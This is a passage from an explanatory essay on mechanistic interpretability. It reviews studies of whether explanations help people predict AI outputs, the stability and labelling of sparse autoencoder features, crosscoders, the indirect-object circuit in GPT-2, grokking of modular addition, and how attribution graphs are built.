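Only the prototype method in the counterfactual test gave a gain clearly above zero. When Hase and Bansal sorted the same responses by type of data, LIME raised accuracy on the income records by about 11 points, and nothing else had a clear effect. Two of the twenty comparisons therefore gave clear results, and about one would be expected by chance if no method worked. Practice may also have contributed to the gains, because participants saw the same material twice and no group did so without explanations.

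Across the five methods, the simple average gain is about 6 points with the explanations in view and almost zero with them out of view. Hase and Bansal suggest that the prototype explanations may help only when people can see them alongside the inputs. Some participants also said that they found it hard to remember what they had learned from the examples when predicting.

The explanations may have been too narrow to help in the forward test, however well people remembered them. In that test, the new input could be quite different from the one explained, whereas in the counterfactual test it was an edited version of the explained input. The confidence intervals are also wide enough for the difference in results to be partly chance. For both reasons, the results don't establish that people forgot the explanations within minutes.

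Some explanations in the counterfactual test applied to too few inputs to be useful. The film-review network classified a sentence about "a bittersweet film" as positive, and Anchor's rule was that the sentence contained the word "bittersweet". The altered sentence described the film as "teary" and changed other words too, and the network classified it as negative. The rule didn't help participants predict this because it applied only to sentences containing "bittersweet". Across all the explanation methods, 7 of 13 participants predicted the output correctly, about the rate expected from guessing.

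Participants also rated how well each explanation showed why the system reached its output. Higher ratings did not reliably go with better predictions. On the film reviews, moving from a rating of 4 to 5 went with an estimated change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points. The composite explanations received some of the highest ratings but did not clearly improve prediction. The study may have missed a small relationship, but these ratings are a poor substitute for testing people's predictions.

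### Fuller explanations and clearer systems

A few other experiments tested what kind of explanation helps people form a mental model of an AI system. In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (2013), Todd Kulesza and colleagues studied 17 people using a music recommender. They varied the explanations' soundness (how truthfully they described the system) and completeness (how much of the system they covered). Completeness improved people's mental models more than soundness did, though very unsound explanations also caused problems. With so few participants, the result is more a reason for further testing than a rule for designing explanations.

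Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested far more people, 3,800 across several experiments, in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021). Participants saw a system that predicted the prices of New York apartments from either two or eight features. Some could see the formula it used, and others could not. People who could see a formula with only two features were best at predicting the system's outputs. But seeing the formula made people worse at noticing when the system had made a large mistake, apparently because they had too much information.

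A formula with two features is short enough to memorise, and anyone who memorised it would have a complete mental model of the system. But the participants could consult the formula as they made their predictions. Their success shows that a simple system is easy to simulate with its description at hand, but does not show how much of the formula they would remember.

Michael Chromik and colleagues came closer to testing whether people can understand a system from explanations of single outputs. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (2021), they showed people without technical training how much each input feature had contributed to individual outputs. Forty people took part in supervised sessions and another 107 online. The participants had to work out from these explanations how the system behaved in general. They thought they understood it, but rated their understanding lower after the researchers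 tested it. The illusion of explanatory depth therefore also occurred with an AI system, after participants had received explanations of its outputs.

In their 2022 paper *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, Krzysztof Gajos and Lena Mamykina had participants make decisions about nutrition with simulated AI advice, and tested what they had learned when the advice was no longer available. When participants received both a recommendation and an explanation, they made better decisions but learned nothing measurable, even if they had to make their own choice before seeing the advice. When they received only an explanation and had to reach the decision themselves, they made better decisions and also learned.

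The study tested learning about nutrition, so it is not direct evidence about understanding an AI system. But it shows that people can use an explanation successfully without retaining anything from it, at least when the explanation comes with the answer. Published explanations of a network's outputs usually do. For example, a reader of the Dallas graph already knows that the output was "Austin", and might learn more if she first had to predict it from the features.

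All these studies predate 2025 and used systems far simpler than current language models. Explanations are now much easier to get. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, an essay rather than an experimental study, conjectures that easy access to outside sources, including AI, will make people overestimate their understanding more often.

### Would researchers do better?

Most participants in these experiments were students or members of the public who spent little time with an unfamiliar system. Interpretability researchers may study one network for months. They intervene on it, see their predictions fail, and have to explain their findings to critical colleagues. Keil thought the illusion arose partly because people rarely have to produce explanations, but researchers often do. They may therefore remember more than a student who looked through 16 examples.

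Ylikoski nonetheless gives several reasons to suspect that scientists are prone to the same illusion. They have the same minds as everyone else, and their training and journals focus much more on data and methods than on how to judge an explanation. They often depend on specialists whose competence they cannot easily check. Rozenblit and Keil's participants could compare their explanations of a zipper with an expert's, but scientists have no correct answer to compare with their own. There is no agreed account of a large language model, for example. Ylikoski presents these reasons as hypotheses for others to test, and some of them concern whole fields rather than individual memory.

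Heck (2026), in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, recommends that scientists expose such illusions by stating their theories formally and recording their plans and predictions before they collect data. Interpretability researchers can easily write down the output they expect before each intervention, which would make a failed prediction hard to explain away. But they can consult their notes while predicting, so a correct prediction would not show what they remember.

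None of the experiments described here tested interpretability researchers or measured how well anyone could predict a network's outputs days after seeing an explanation. An experiment that did both would not be hard to design. One group of researchers could study attribution graphs for a set of prompts, while another group saw only the same prompts and their outputs. Both groups would then predict the effects of interventions on new prompts, the first group once with the graphs and once without them. A month later, both groups would make predictions again from memory.

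The first group's results on the first day would show how much they depended on having the graphs in front of them, and any further decline over the month would show how much they had forgotten. The second group's results would show how much people can learn from the examples alone. If only some of the new prompts closely resembled the originals, the experiment could also distinguish forgetting from difficulty applying what was learned to unfamiliar prompts, which Hase and Bansal's two tests could not do. The researchers would need to keep a copy of the original network for the later test so that retraining could not affect the results.

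## Experiments on whether features stay the same and keep their meaning

A mental model must have parts that a person can reason with. In the two-unit network, the parts were the units. For a language model, the obvious candidates are features. A researcher who knows that one feature stands for Texas and another for capitals could use this knowledge on new prompts, provided that repeating the analysis would find the same features and that their labels hold for text she has not looked at.

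### Why single units make poor parts

In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, Sawant and Krejčí (2026) argue that single units are hard to interpret because of superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units. Each feature therefore involves several units, and each unit takes part in several features.

Two units are enough to show how this works. Suppose their activations can be negative, and the network has to represent three features. It can give them three directions, 120 degrees apart:

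p = (1, 0), q = (−0.5, 0.87), r = (−0.5, −0.87).

When only p is present, the activations are (1, 0). We read a feature's strength by multiplying each activation by the matching number in the feature's direction and adding the results. This gives 1 for p and −0.5 for q and r, and ReLU turns the negative readings into 0, so all three readings are correct. But if q and r occur together, the activations add up to (−1, 0), and the readings for q and r are each 0.5 instead of 1. So the arrangement works well only when few features are active at once. That is plausible for language, since a specific feature, such as one for Texas, is irrelevant to most sentences.

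Someone who watched only unit 1 would see its activation change with all three features. A value of −0.5 could mean either q or r.

### How a sparse autoencoder finds and labels features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to recover directions like p, q and r from the activations alone. Its encoder turns the activations *x* into a longer list of feature strengths *f*, and its decoder uses those strengths to rebuild the activations:

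f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Here the W's are tables of weights, the b's are lists of constants, and σ is a rule such as ReLU that prevents negative strengths. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. Training adjusts all these values to reduce a quantity called the loss:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(f).

The first term measures how badly the decoder rebuilds the activations. The second penalises using many features, often by adding up their strengths, and λ sets the size of the penalty. For example, the decoder can rebuild (1, 0) perfectly from p at strength 1, or from p, q and r at strengths 2, 1 and 1. With λ = 0.1 the penalties are 0.1 and 0.4, so training favours using p alone. A common variant, TopK, has no such penalty. It keeps the *k* largest strengths and sets the rest to 0.

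Training produces directions without names, so Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, labelled features by giving a language model passages that activated a feature to varying degrees and asking for a description that fitted them. Researchers can then score a label by testing whether another language model can use it to identify other passages that activate the feature. A label is thus a guess, based on a sample of text, about when a feature is active, and doesn't directly describe how the feature affects the network's output.

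### Two lists from the same network

An SAE starts training from random values. If the network really contains one definite set of features, the starting values should not matter much.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this on Pythia 160M, a small language model. They trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on the same layer, using the same text in the same order, and changed only the random starting weights. Because the order of features in an SAE is arbitrary, they used an algorithm to pair each feature in one SAE with a feature in the other so that the average similarity was as high as possible. They measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching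 by decoder weights gave it the same counterpart, with a cosine of at least 0.7 in both cases.

Only 42 per cent of the features met this standard. The figure was 30 per cent for SAEs with about 131,000 features trained on a larger language model, Llama 3 8B. A cosine of 0.7, which corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees, is a stricter standard than it sounds, because random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular.

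Many of the unshared features had good labels. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.87 out of 1. Its nearest available counterpart in the other SAE responded to characters inside longer words. Someone who trained only that other SAE might never have learned that the network distinguished those abbreviations. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs, about 35 per cent of the features in a typical one appeared in none of the other eight.

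The network and its mechanisms stayed the same throughout, and only the researchers' description of them changed. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE offers a useful way to divide up a network's activations, rather than a complete list of the features the network uses.

### Can better training make the lists agree?

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) reply in *Position* that this conclusion is too pessimistic. They argue that researchers should measure consistency routinely and choose training methods that improve it. TopK SAEs on Pythia 160M reached 0.80 on their measure, which is the average cosine similarity between paired features.

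This doesn't contradict the figure of 42 per cent, because an average similarity is a different quantity from the share of features that pass a threshold. Song and colleagues also chose, for each type of SAE, the settings that gave the most consistent features. But they found TopK more consistent than the standard ReLU type, while Paulo and Belrose found the reverse. The two papers used different measures and studied different parts of their networks, so it is hard to say which result is more general.

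Song and colleagues also prove that two SAEs must learn the same features, apart from their order and scale, if both rebuild the data perfectly with exactly *k* active features each time and satisfy a condition that rules out ambiguous combinations. The proof relies on a special set of k × C(d, k)² examples, where *d* is the number of features and C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* of them. With 16 features and 3 active at a time, the set contains 3 × 560², or 940,800 examples. With thousands of features the number is enormous, and real SAEs never rebuild activations perfectly. The theorem therefore shows that agreement is possible in principle, but experiments are needed to measure how close real SAEs come.

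In experiments on artificial data, where the researchers knew the true features, two SAEs could disagree even when both had recovered those features well. SAEs with room for 160 features, trained on data with only 80, recovered the true ones with an average similarity of 0.95. Two such SAEs agreed with each other only to 0.77, because their spare entries differed. SAEs with too few entries recovered the true features less accurately and also agreed less with each other.

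On Pythia 160M, features that were active more often were more consistent across runs. The rarest features had an average similarity of 0.51, and the most frequent had 0.96. This could be a problem for safety research, where the features of most interest, such as any connected with deception, may be rare.

In the largest study of the problem, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, an early language model, and estimated how likely each feature was to reappear in a new run. About 52 per cent of features reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the other runs, and about 10 per cent reappeared in at most 5 per cent. Removing unstable features harmed the reconstruction and the network's predictions far less than removing stable features did, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable ones. Unstable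 features also tended to respond to word fragments and punctuation, while stable features more often responded to phrases and broader groups of meanings.

With longer training, the share of unstable features levelled off at about 8 per cent after 10 billion tokens. Gerasimov and colleagues think many of these features reflect a free choice of axes, as when two surveyors describe positions in the same field, one using north and east and the other north-east and north-west. Unstable features from different runs pointed in different directions but lay largely within the same region of activation space. On this account, the network determines the region, while the particular features found in it partly depend on the SAE's random start. The researchers reproduced the effect in artificial data, though they accept that it may not explain every unstable feature.

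Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, found that the share of features that reappear across runs can depend heavily on how many features the SAE uses at a time. On Pythia-70m, a still smaller network, 64 per cent of features reappeared in both of two other runs when the SAE used 64 features at a time, compared with 56 per cent at 128 and only 3 per cent at 256. The researchers could also predict which features would reappear using measurements from a single SAE, ranking a stable feature above an unstable one about 87 per cent of the time. The best single predictor was how close a feature's direction lay to its neighbours. Features in crowded regions were *more* likely to recur, which surprised the researchers. Matched features had similar directions and were also active on largely the same words.

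Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, added a penalty on large weights. This raised the share of strictly matched features on Pythia-70m from under 2 per cent to about 35 per cent of those still in use after training. But most features fell out of use, and in one SAE only 1,699 of 16,384 remained. They suspect that much of the benefit came from having fewer features, but they did not compare the result with an SAE that had fewer features from the start.

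| Study | Network | Test of stability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | Same counterpart by encoder and decoder, cosine at least 0.7 | 30% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia 160M | Same test | 42% |
| Song and colleagues | Pythia 160M | Average cosine between paired features | 0.80 |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | Decoder match in at least 95% of 95 other runs | 52% |
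| Lim and colleagues | Pythia-70m | Decoder match in both of two other runs | 64%, 56% or 3%, depending on *k* |
| Jedryszek and Crook | Pythia-70m | Strict encoder and decoder match among surviving features | Under 2%, or about 35% with the weight penalty |

The last two rows concern the same layer of the same network. The different tests don't fully explain the gap between the results, because Jedryszek and Crook's ordinary SAEs scored below 10 per cent even on decoder directions alone. Their lists were twice as long as those of Lim and colleagues, and Paulo and Belrose found that longer lists agree less. A figure for feature stability therefore means little without the SAE's size and settings.

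### Is there one correct list?

Even if every run produced the same list of features, a larger or smaller SAE might produce a different list. Leask and colleagues asked whether SAEs find *canonical* units, meaning a unique and complete set of units that can't be broken down further.

To test completeness, the researchers added features from a larger SAE to a smaller one, one at a time. Some features improved the reconstruction, which meant they supplied something the smaller SAE lacked. Others made it worse because the smaller SAE already had similar features, so the same information was counted twice. When the researchers doubled an SAE for GPT-2 from 768 to 1,536 features, 657 features in the larger SAE had no close counterpart in the smaller one, including one for the phrase "make sure".

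To test whether features can be broken down, they trained a second SAE on the feature directions of the first. This "meta-SAE" broke a feature for Albert Einstein into features for science, famous people, Germany, words that begin with a capital E and a few others. Given only the labels of the components, a language model picked the original feature from five options 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. The components accounted for only about 55 per cent of the variation in the feature directions.

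Their example of coloured shapes shows why long lists contain such compounds. Three colours and three shapes need only six features, but a blue square activates two of them. With a list of nine features, one for each combination, only one is active for each coloured shape. The sparsity penalty is therefore lower for the longer list, even though it contains no new information.

Leask and colleagues recommend choosing the size of an SAE to suit the task. This need not rule out having a mental model of the network. A mechanic can think of a car as having a braking system or as having pads, discs and brake lines, and both descriptions are correct. But two researchers who have learned feature lists of different sizes will need a way to translate between them.

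### Labels that fail where nobody looked

A larger SAE may replace one feature with several more specific ones. For example, a feature for mathematics may split into features for algebra and geometry. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found an SAE with separate features for words beginning with a lowercase "l" and an uppercase "L". Such splitting is fairly harmless, because anyone who inspects the two features can see how they were split.

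They also found a worse problem, which they call absorption. One SAE for the language model Gemma 2 2B had a feature that was active on nearly every word starting with "S" that the researchers tried, but not on "short". The SAE had another feature for the word "short", which signalled the first letter instead.

Chanin and colleagues confirmed this by intervening on the "short" feature. Switching it off greatly reduced the network's tendency to name "S" as the first letter. Switching it off had little effect when they first removed the part of the feature's direction that stood for "starts with S".

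This happens because the loss penalizes the total strength of the active features as well as reconstruction error. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" are perpendicular directions of length 1. With a separate feature for each, the word "short" activates two features at strength 1, for a total of 2. A single feature of length 1 pointing midway between the two directions gives an equally good reconstruction at strength √2, or about 1.41, so the penalty is smaller. Whenever a specific feature always occurs together with a general one, training can lower the penalty in this way by keeping the general feature off where the specific one is active. In a simulation with four known features, the SAE recovered all of them perfectly when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one occurred only in the presence of another.

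Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested on a language model, including hundreds of published ones. The usual way of labelling a feature, which is to look at passages that activate it, cannot reveal absorption. Those passages all contain words starting with "S", so the label fits them, but they don't include the passages where the feature should be active and isn't. Someone who relied on a feature for deception to catch every deceptive answer could miss some for the same reason.

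High label scores are also weak evidence because features can earn them even when the network or part of the SAE is random. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, and some of the features still received high-scoring labels. Stability did distinguish this network from a trained one, because few of the random network's features reappeared from run to run. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026) used a trained network but fixed the SAE's feature directions or activation patterns at random values. These partly random SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones, and did about as well at editing the network's behaviour. In artificial data with known features, three of the four types of SAE tested recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features while still accounting for about 71 per cent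 of the variation in the data.

That last result is far worse than Song and colleagues' best result on artificial data, where a TopK SAE of the right size recovered the true features with an average similarity of 0.97. A standard SAE of the same size reached only 0.63. The data in that test had only 16 features, so the difference from Korznikov and colleagues' result may be partly due to how hard the artificial task was. Neither result shows how many real features an SAE finds in a language model, because nobody has a list of the true features there.

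### Do features work on new kinds of data?

Researchers can test whether SAE features are useful on data that nobody used to select them, without settling whether those features are the true ones. Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported such a test in March 2025 in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*. The task was to detect harmful requests from users, and the team compared SAEs mainly with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on a network's activations using labelled examples.

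The probe was almost perfect, even on kinds of prompts absent from its training data. A detector using a single SAE feature could not fit even the training examples. Detectors combining about 20 features fitted the training examples well and also worked on similar prompts, but did clearly worse than the probe on new kinds of prompts. In response, the team gave SAE research a lower priority.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for detecting concepts in two Gemma 2 language models and for steering the models towards those concepts. Asking for the concept in the prompt steered the models best. One of the best detection methods subtracted the average activations for text without the concept from the average for text with it. SAEs were not competitive at either task.

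Good labels do not guarantee good steering either. In Jedryszek and Crook's ordinary SAEs, the correlation between a feature's label score and its success in steering was only 0.06. With the weight penalty, the correlation rose to 0.14, and the success rate for features with valid labels rose from 6 to 13 per cent. So a researcher who knows what a feature responds to often cannot predict what strengthening it will do, although a mental model ought to support that kind of prediction.

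These comparisons somewhat understate how useful SAEs are for discovery. A probe needs labelled examples, so someone has to know what to look for. An SAE can reveal the Supreme Court abbreviations without anyone having thought of them. But an unexpected feature is only a hypothesis about the network, and its label needs testing on data chosen to include cases where the label might fail.

### After the network changes

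Developers usually train a language model on a huge collection of text, then fine-tune this base network to follow instructions and hold conversations. A researcher who has learned the features of the base network may want to know how many remain in the fine-tuned network.

The simplest test is to apply the old SAE to the new network, as Connor Kissane and colleagues did in 2024 in *SAEs (Usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*. The old SAEs generally still reconstructed the new activations well, though not for every pair of networks in the study. This suggests that fine-tuning often leaves much of the structure in place, but it doesn't show that each feature kept its meaning, because reconstruction can remain good overall while some features respond to different text.

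Anthropic researchers introduced another method in 2024, the crosscoder, which learns one list of features for both networks at once. Each feature has a single strength but two directions, one for rebuilding the activations of network A and one for those of network B:

loss = ‖x_A − x̂_A‖² + ‖x_B − x̂_B‖² + λ Σ fᵢ (‖dᵢ,A‖ + ‖dᵢ,B‖).

Here fᵢ is the strength of feature *i*, and ‖dᵢ,A‖ and ‖dᵢ,B‖ are the lengths of its two directions. If both are long, the feature seems to exist in both networks. If the direction for the base network has length 0, fine-tuning seems to have created the feature.

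Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, showed that this reading can be wrong. Suppose a feature has a strength of 1 and contributes 0.04 to the base network's activations, with λ = 0.1. Leaving out the contribution adds an error of 0.04², or 0.0016. Including it in full removes that error but adds a penalty of 0.004. Training therefore shrinks the feature's direction for the base network to 0, and the feature looks new when it is not. In a second artefact, the crosscoder represents a shared concept with separate features for each network, so the concept seems to have disappeared from one and appeared in the other. Replacing the penalty with a limit on how many features can be active, much as in TopK, greatly reduced both problems. Some features that appeared only in the chat network were then easy to interpret, such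 as those related to refusing requests.

A fresh SAE trained on the new network can miss features even if fine-tuning changed nothing. In the random-start experiments on Llama 3 8B, 70 per cent of the features failed to reappear when only the SAE's starting values changed, so finding 70 per cent missing after fine-tuning is no evidence that fine-tuning changed anything. Shared starting values may cause the opposite mistake of overstating how many features carry over. Paulo and Belrose report that every SAE in Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection, began from the same random values, and they suspect that this explains why other researchers matched features so well between neighbouring layers. A fair test of carry-over needs different starting values and a comparison group in which the network stayed the same.

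Structure larger than a single feature may carry over better. Unstable features shared a region of activation space across runs, and Lim and colleagues cite 2024 work in which the overall arrangement of SAE features recurred across different language models, especially in the middle layers. The shared space of verbalizable representations that Gurnee and colleagues described in July 2026 may also carry over. If a network represents what it can verbalize in a common space, a researcher could learn to read that space once instead of relearning a list of features for each version. The space would carry over only if the same directions in it corresponded to the same words after retraining.

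### Words for explanations, parts for mental models

An explanation of a particular output can still hold despite most of these problems. The account of "Austin" is much easier to follow in terms of Texas and capitals than in terms of thousands of activations. The intervention that changed the answer to "Sacramento" still supports that account, even if features trained from another random start would have divided up Texas differently. The label only had to fit the prompts in question, so its failure to fit others would not matter.

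The same features have to meet a higher standard in a mental model, because the person means to use them on prompts she has not seen. A gap like the one at "short" then leads directly to a wrong prediction. Nobody could memorise 16,000 labels, let alone 131,000, so she would have to remember the few that matter to her and look up the rest. That works as long as she keeps the same SAE and network. If colleagues train a new SAE, many of the features on her list may have no counterpart in it.

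Even a perfectly stable list of features would leave out how they affect one another. The three versions of the two-unit network have the same units and differ only in *c*, so a complete description of the units would be the same for all three. In Grimm's terms, a list of features supplies the nodes of a causal map without its arrows. It may include Dallas, Texas and Austin without showing that the Dallas feature activates the Texas feature. Attribution graphs supply the arrows for one prompt at a time.

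## Experiments on whether circuits hold beyond the prompts studied

An arrow between two features in a circuit diagram means that the first affects the second, so researchers test it by changing the first and watching the second. The test shows that the effect exists on the prompt they used. To rely on the arrow in a mental model of the network, a person also needs to know which other prompts it holds for, whether it survives retraining, and whether a different diagram would have passed the same test.

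### Swapping activations between two runs

Researchers can often read information off a network's activations that the network never uses. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, compare this to throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. Someone with good enough instruments might work out the word from the ripples, but the word plays no part in what the pond does. Researchers therefore have to intervene on a network to find out what information it uses.

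The standard intervention for finding circuits is activation patching, which needs two prompts. Researchers run the network on both and save its activations. They then rerun the first prompt, replacing one component's activation with its value from the second. If the output changes, that component carried information that differs between the prompts and affects the output.

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, used a refined version of this method to study how GPT-2 small predicts "Mary" after the words "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The network has 144 attention heads, components that weight the earlier words in a text and copy information from them. Over 100,000 sentences, the researchers found that the network's score (called a logit) for the right name was on average 3.56 higher than its score for the wrong one, a gap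 that makes the right name about 35 times as probable.

The second prompt was the same sentence with three unrelated names, which kept the grammar but removed the right answer. The researchers overwrote each head's contribution to the output in turn, leaving the routes through other heads alone. Overwriting any of three heads made the gap much smaller. These heads mostly attended to "Mary" and copied whatever name they attended to, so the researchers called them name movers. They then looked for the heads that influenced where the name movers attended, found four, and continued backwards through the network.

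The result was a circuit of 26 heads in seven groups. Its main groups carry out three steps that a person can easily remember:

1. Find the names in the sentence.
2. Rule out any name that appears twice.
3. Output the name that is left.

Two other heads make the right name less likely, perhaps to keep the network from giving that name too high a probability. Others, the backup name movers, start moving names to the output when researchers switch off the regular name movers. An experimenter who removes a component to see what it does may therefore be watching a different mechanism from the one that normally runs.

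Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that neuroscientists have met this problem too. Suddenly silencing a certain brain region disrupts a zebra finch's song, but a bird with permanent damage there recovers its song. In language models, the amount of such self-repair varies from one input to another. The results of activation patching can also depend on how researchers construct the second prompt and how they score the output.

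Wang and colleagues set three tests for their circuit. It should perform the task as well as the whole network, contain everything the network uses for the task, and contain nothing else. It did much better than a simpler circuit but failed the hardest versions of these tests. The researchers studied only attention heads, not the MLPs, which are layers between the attention layers that process each word's position separately. The network still performed the task when they removed any single MLP except the first, but it failed when they removed all the later ones together. The three steps therefore summarize part of the mechanism well.

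### The same circuit on different sentences

Unlike an explanation of one output, this circuit is based on many sentences, which the researchers generated by filling 15 templates with random names, places and objects. We can reasonably expect it to work for a similar sentence, such as one beginning "When Anna and Tom went to the park". Experiments are needed to find out how far it holds beyond sentences like these.

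Even the model's measured behaviour can differ between studies. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that GPT-2 small got 79.7 per cent of prompts right, whereas Wang and colleagues found that it preferred the right name to the wrong one 99.3 per cent of the time. Different scoring may partly explain the gap, since it is easier to rank "Mary" above "John" than above every other word. But someone who remembered only that GPT-2 small can do this task would not expect it to fail on a fifth of the prompts.

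In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Jatin Nainani and colleagues altered the sentences so that the three-step procedure should fail. For example, they repeated both names, which left no unrepeated name to output. The circuit still worked, and the network reused all of its components while adding some connections.

The circuit held on those sentences, but someone who had learned the three steps would have predicted failure. The diagram of components applied to more sentences than the summary in words, which is the part a person is likely to remember.

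### A network described for every input

The closest anyone has come to a complete mental model of a trained transformer (the type of network behind current language models) is for one that does clock arithmetic. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers from 0 to 112, starting again from 0 after 112. For example, 100 + 50 is 150, which becomes 37 after subtracting 113. The network was trained on 30 per cent of the 12,769 (113 × 113) possible inputs. At first it memorised those and failed on the rest, but after about 10,000 passes through the training data it answered nearly all the inputs correctly.

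The researchers found that the network turns addition into rotation. It represents each number *a* as an angle around a circle, *wa*, using the sine and cosine of that angle. It combines the sines and cosines for *a* and *b* to get those for the angle *w*(*a* + *b*), using the identity

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

and a similar one for the sine. It then scores each candidate answer *c* by

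cos(w(a + b − c)).

Here *w* is 2πk/113 for some whole number *k*, so the cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is the right answer. The network does this at five frequencies, with *k* equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and adds up the results.

A single frequency would leave only a small margin between the right answer and some wrong ones. For 100 + 50, where the right answer is 37, *k* = 14 alone gives 37 a score of 1 and 36 a score of 0.71. With all five frequencies counted equally, 37 scores 5 and 36 scores about −2, because the waves all peak together at the right answer and mostly cancel elsewhere.

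The network's weights and activations have the repeating structure that this account predicts. A formula with only these five waves accounts for 95 per cent of the variation in the network's output scores, and replacing the real scores with the formula's slightly reduced the network's error. Removing the five frequencies reduced performance to chance, while removing all the others improved it a little.

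A person who learns this account can do what Sharkey and colleagues' definition of understanding requires. She can predict the output for every input, say which interventions would destroy the ability and which would be harmless, and explain why. She needs to remember only one idea and five numbers. The fit is still approximate, and mathematicians understood the task long before anyone trained a network on it.

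The account also holds for some other networks. Nanda and colleagues got broadly similar results when they varied the number of layers and the amount of training data, and when they replaced 113 with other primes. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) reports that networks whose weights can take only two or three values tend to learn similar algorithms, although noise made them harder to interpret.

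Changing the task causes more problems for these wave-based methods, which *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) notes are specific to modular addition. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) adds that exact analysis is hard for other kinds of modular arithmetic because not all of them have a known algorithm. Researchers recognised the rotation in modular addition partly because they already knew the trigonometry.

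### A different algorithm for the same task

Later in 2023, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues showed in *The Clock and the Pizza* that other networks solve the same addition task differently. Small changes to a network's settings or starting weights could lead it to learn another algorithm, and some networks ran more than one in parallel.

The "clock" is the rotation just described. In the "pizza" algorithm, the network averages the two points on the circle instead of multiplying their sines and cosines. The average of the points at angles *wa* and *wb* lies at

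cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

The second bracket depends only on the sum, so the midpoints of all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the centre, like points along one cut through a pizza. Later parts of the network can work out the answer from that line. The factor in front depends on the difference between *a* and *b*. When that factor is close to 0, the midpoint is near the centre and that frequency gives hardly any information.

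Someone who has learned the clock account could apply it to a pizza network and predict every answer correctly, since both networks add correctly. But she would be wrong about the intermediate steps, and she would not expect the network's confidence to depend on how far apart the two numbers are. She is in the same position as the reader whose rule for the two-unit network gave the right outputs for the wrong reason. Even a complete mental model of one network is only a hypothesis about another network that does the same task.

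### How researchers build an attribution graph

Language models do too many things for anyone to check every input, and the algorithm behind most of their behaviour is unknown. Attribution graphs, which Anthropic researchers presented in two papers in March 2025, start from a single prompt instead. The Dallas graph described earlier is one example. Ameisen and colleagues describe the method step by step.

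The researchers first train a more readable substitute for the network's MLP layers. Each feature reads the activations at one layer and can contribute to the outputs of that MLP layer and all later ones. They train the substitute to reproduce the real layers' outputs with few active features. In an 18-layer test network, a substitute with 10 million features gave the same most likely next token as the original on only half of a set of prompts. The set excluded prompts where the original's prediction was wrong or had very high confidence.

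To study a particular prompt, the researchers add a correction at every layer and position that cancels the substitute's error on that prompt. They also hold fixed the attention patterns (how strongly each head attended to each word) and the factors the network uses to rescale its activations. The substitute's output then matches the original network's exactly, but only because of the corrections.

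With those parts fixed, each feature's input is a simple sum of contributions from earlier features, words and corrections. The strength of the arrow from feature *s* to feature *t* is

A = a_s × w,

where a_s is the activation of *s* and *w* is the weight of the connection. Suppose a Texas feature has activation 4, a feature for capitals has activation 3, and both connect to a "say Austin" feature with weight 0.5. The arrows have strengths 2 and 1.5, so together they contribute 3.5.

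The formula also shows why a graph explains only one prompt. The activation a_s and the corrections are specific to that prompt. So is part of *w*, because information that travels between words goes through attention patterns, which the researchers held fixed at their values for that prompt. On a new prompt all of these change, so an arrow may shrink, grow or vanish.

A full graph can have millions of arrows even for a short prompt, so the researchers prune it. They rank the nodes by their influence on the output along all routes and discard the weakest. This typically removes nine nodes in ten and loses about 20 per cent of the behaviour explained. For one prompt about an acronym, the default setting left 55 nodes, while a less severe setting left 236 and explained more of the behaviour. Researchers then group related features by hand into the boxes shown in published diagrams. For example,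 one box might combine several features that respond to the word "digital" in different contexts.

Because the graph describes the substitute, the last step is to test the graph by intervening on the original network. The researchers suppress or strengthen a group of features and check whether other features and the output change as the graph predicts. Across many pairs of features, the graph's estimate of one feature's influence on the other had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of switching the first feature off. Predictions were reasonably accurate one layer after an intervention but much less accurate many layers later.

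These checks are coarser than the graphs. The researchers usually changed whole groups of features and chose the range of layers that produced the largest effect. They also kept attention patterns fixed, so the experiments did not show how an intervention might have redirected attention.

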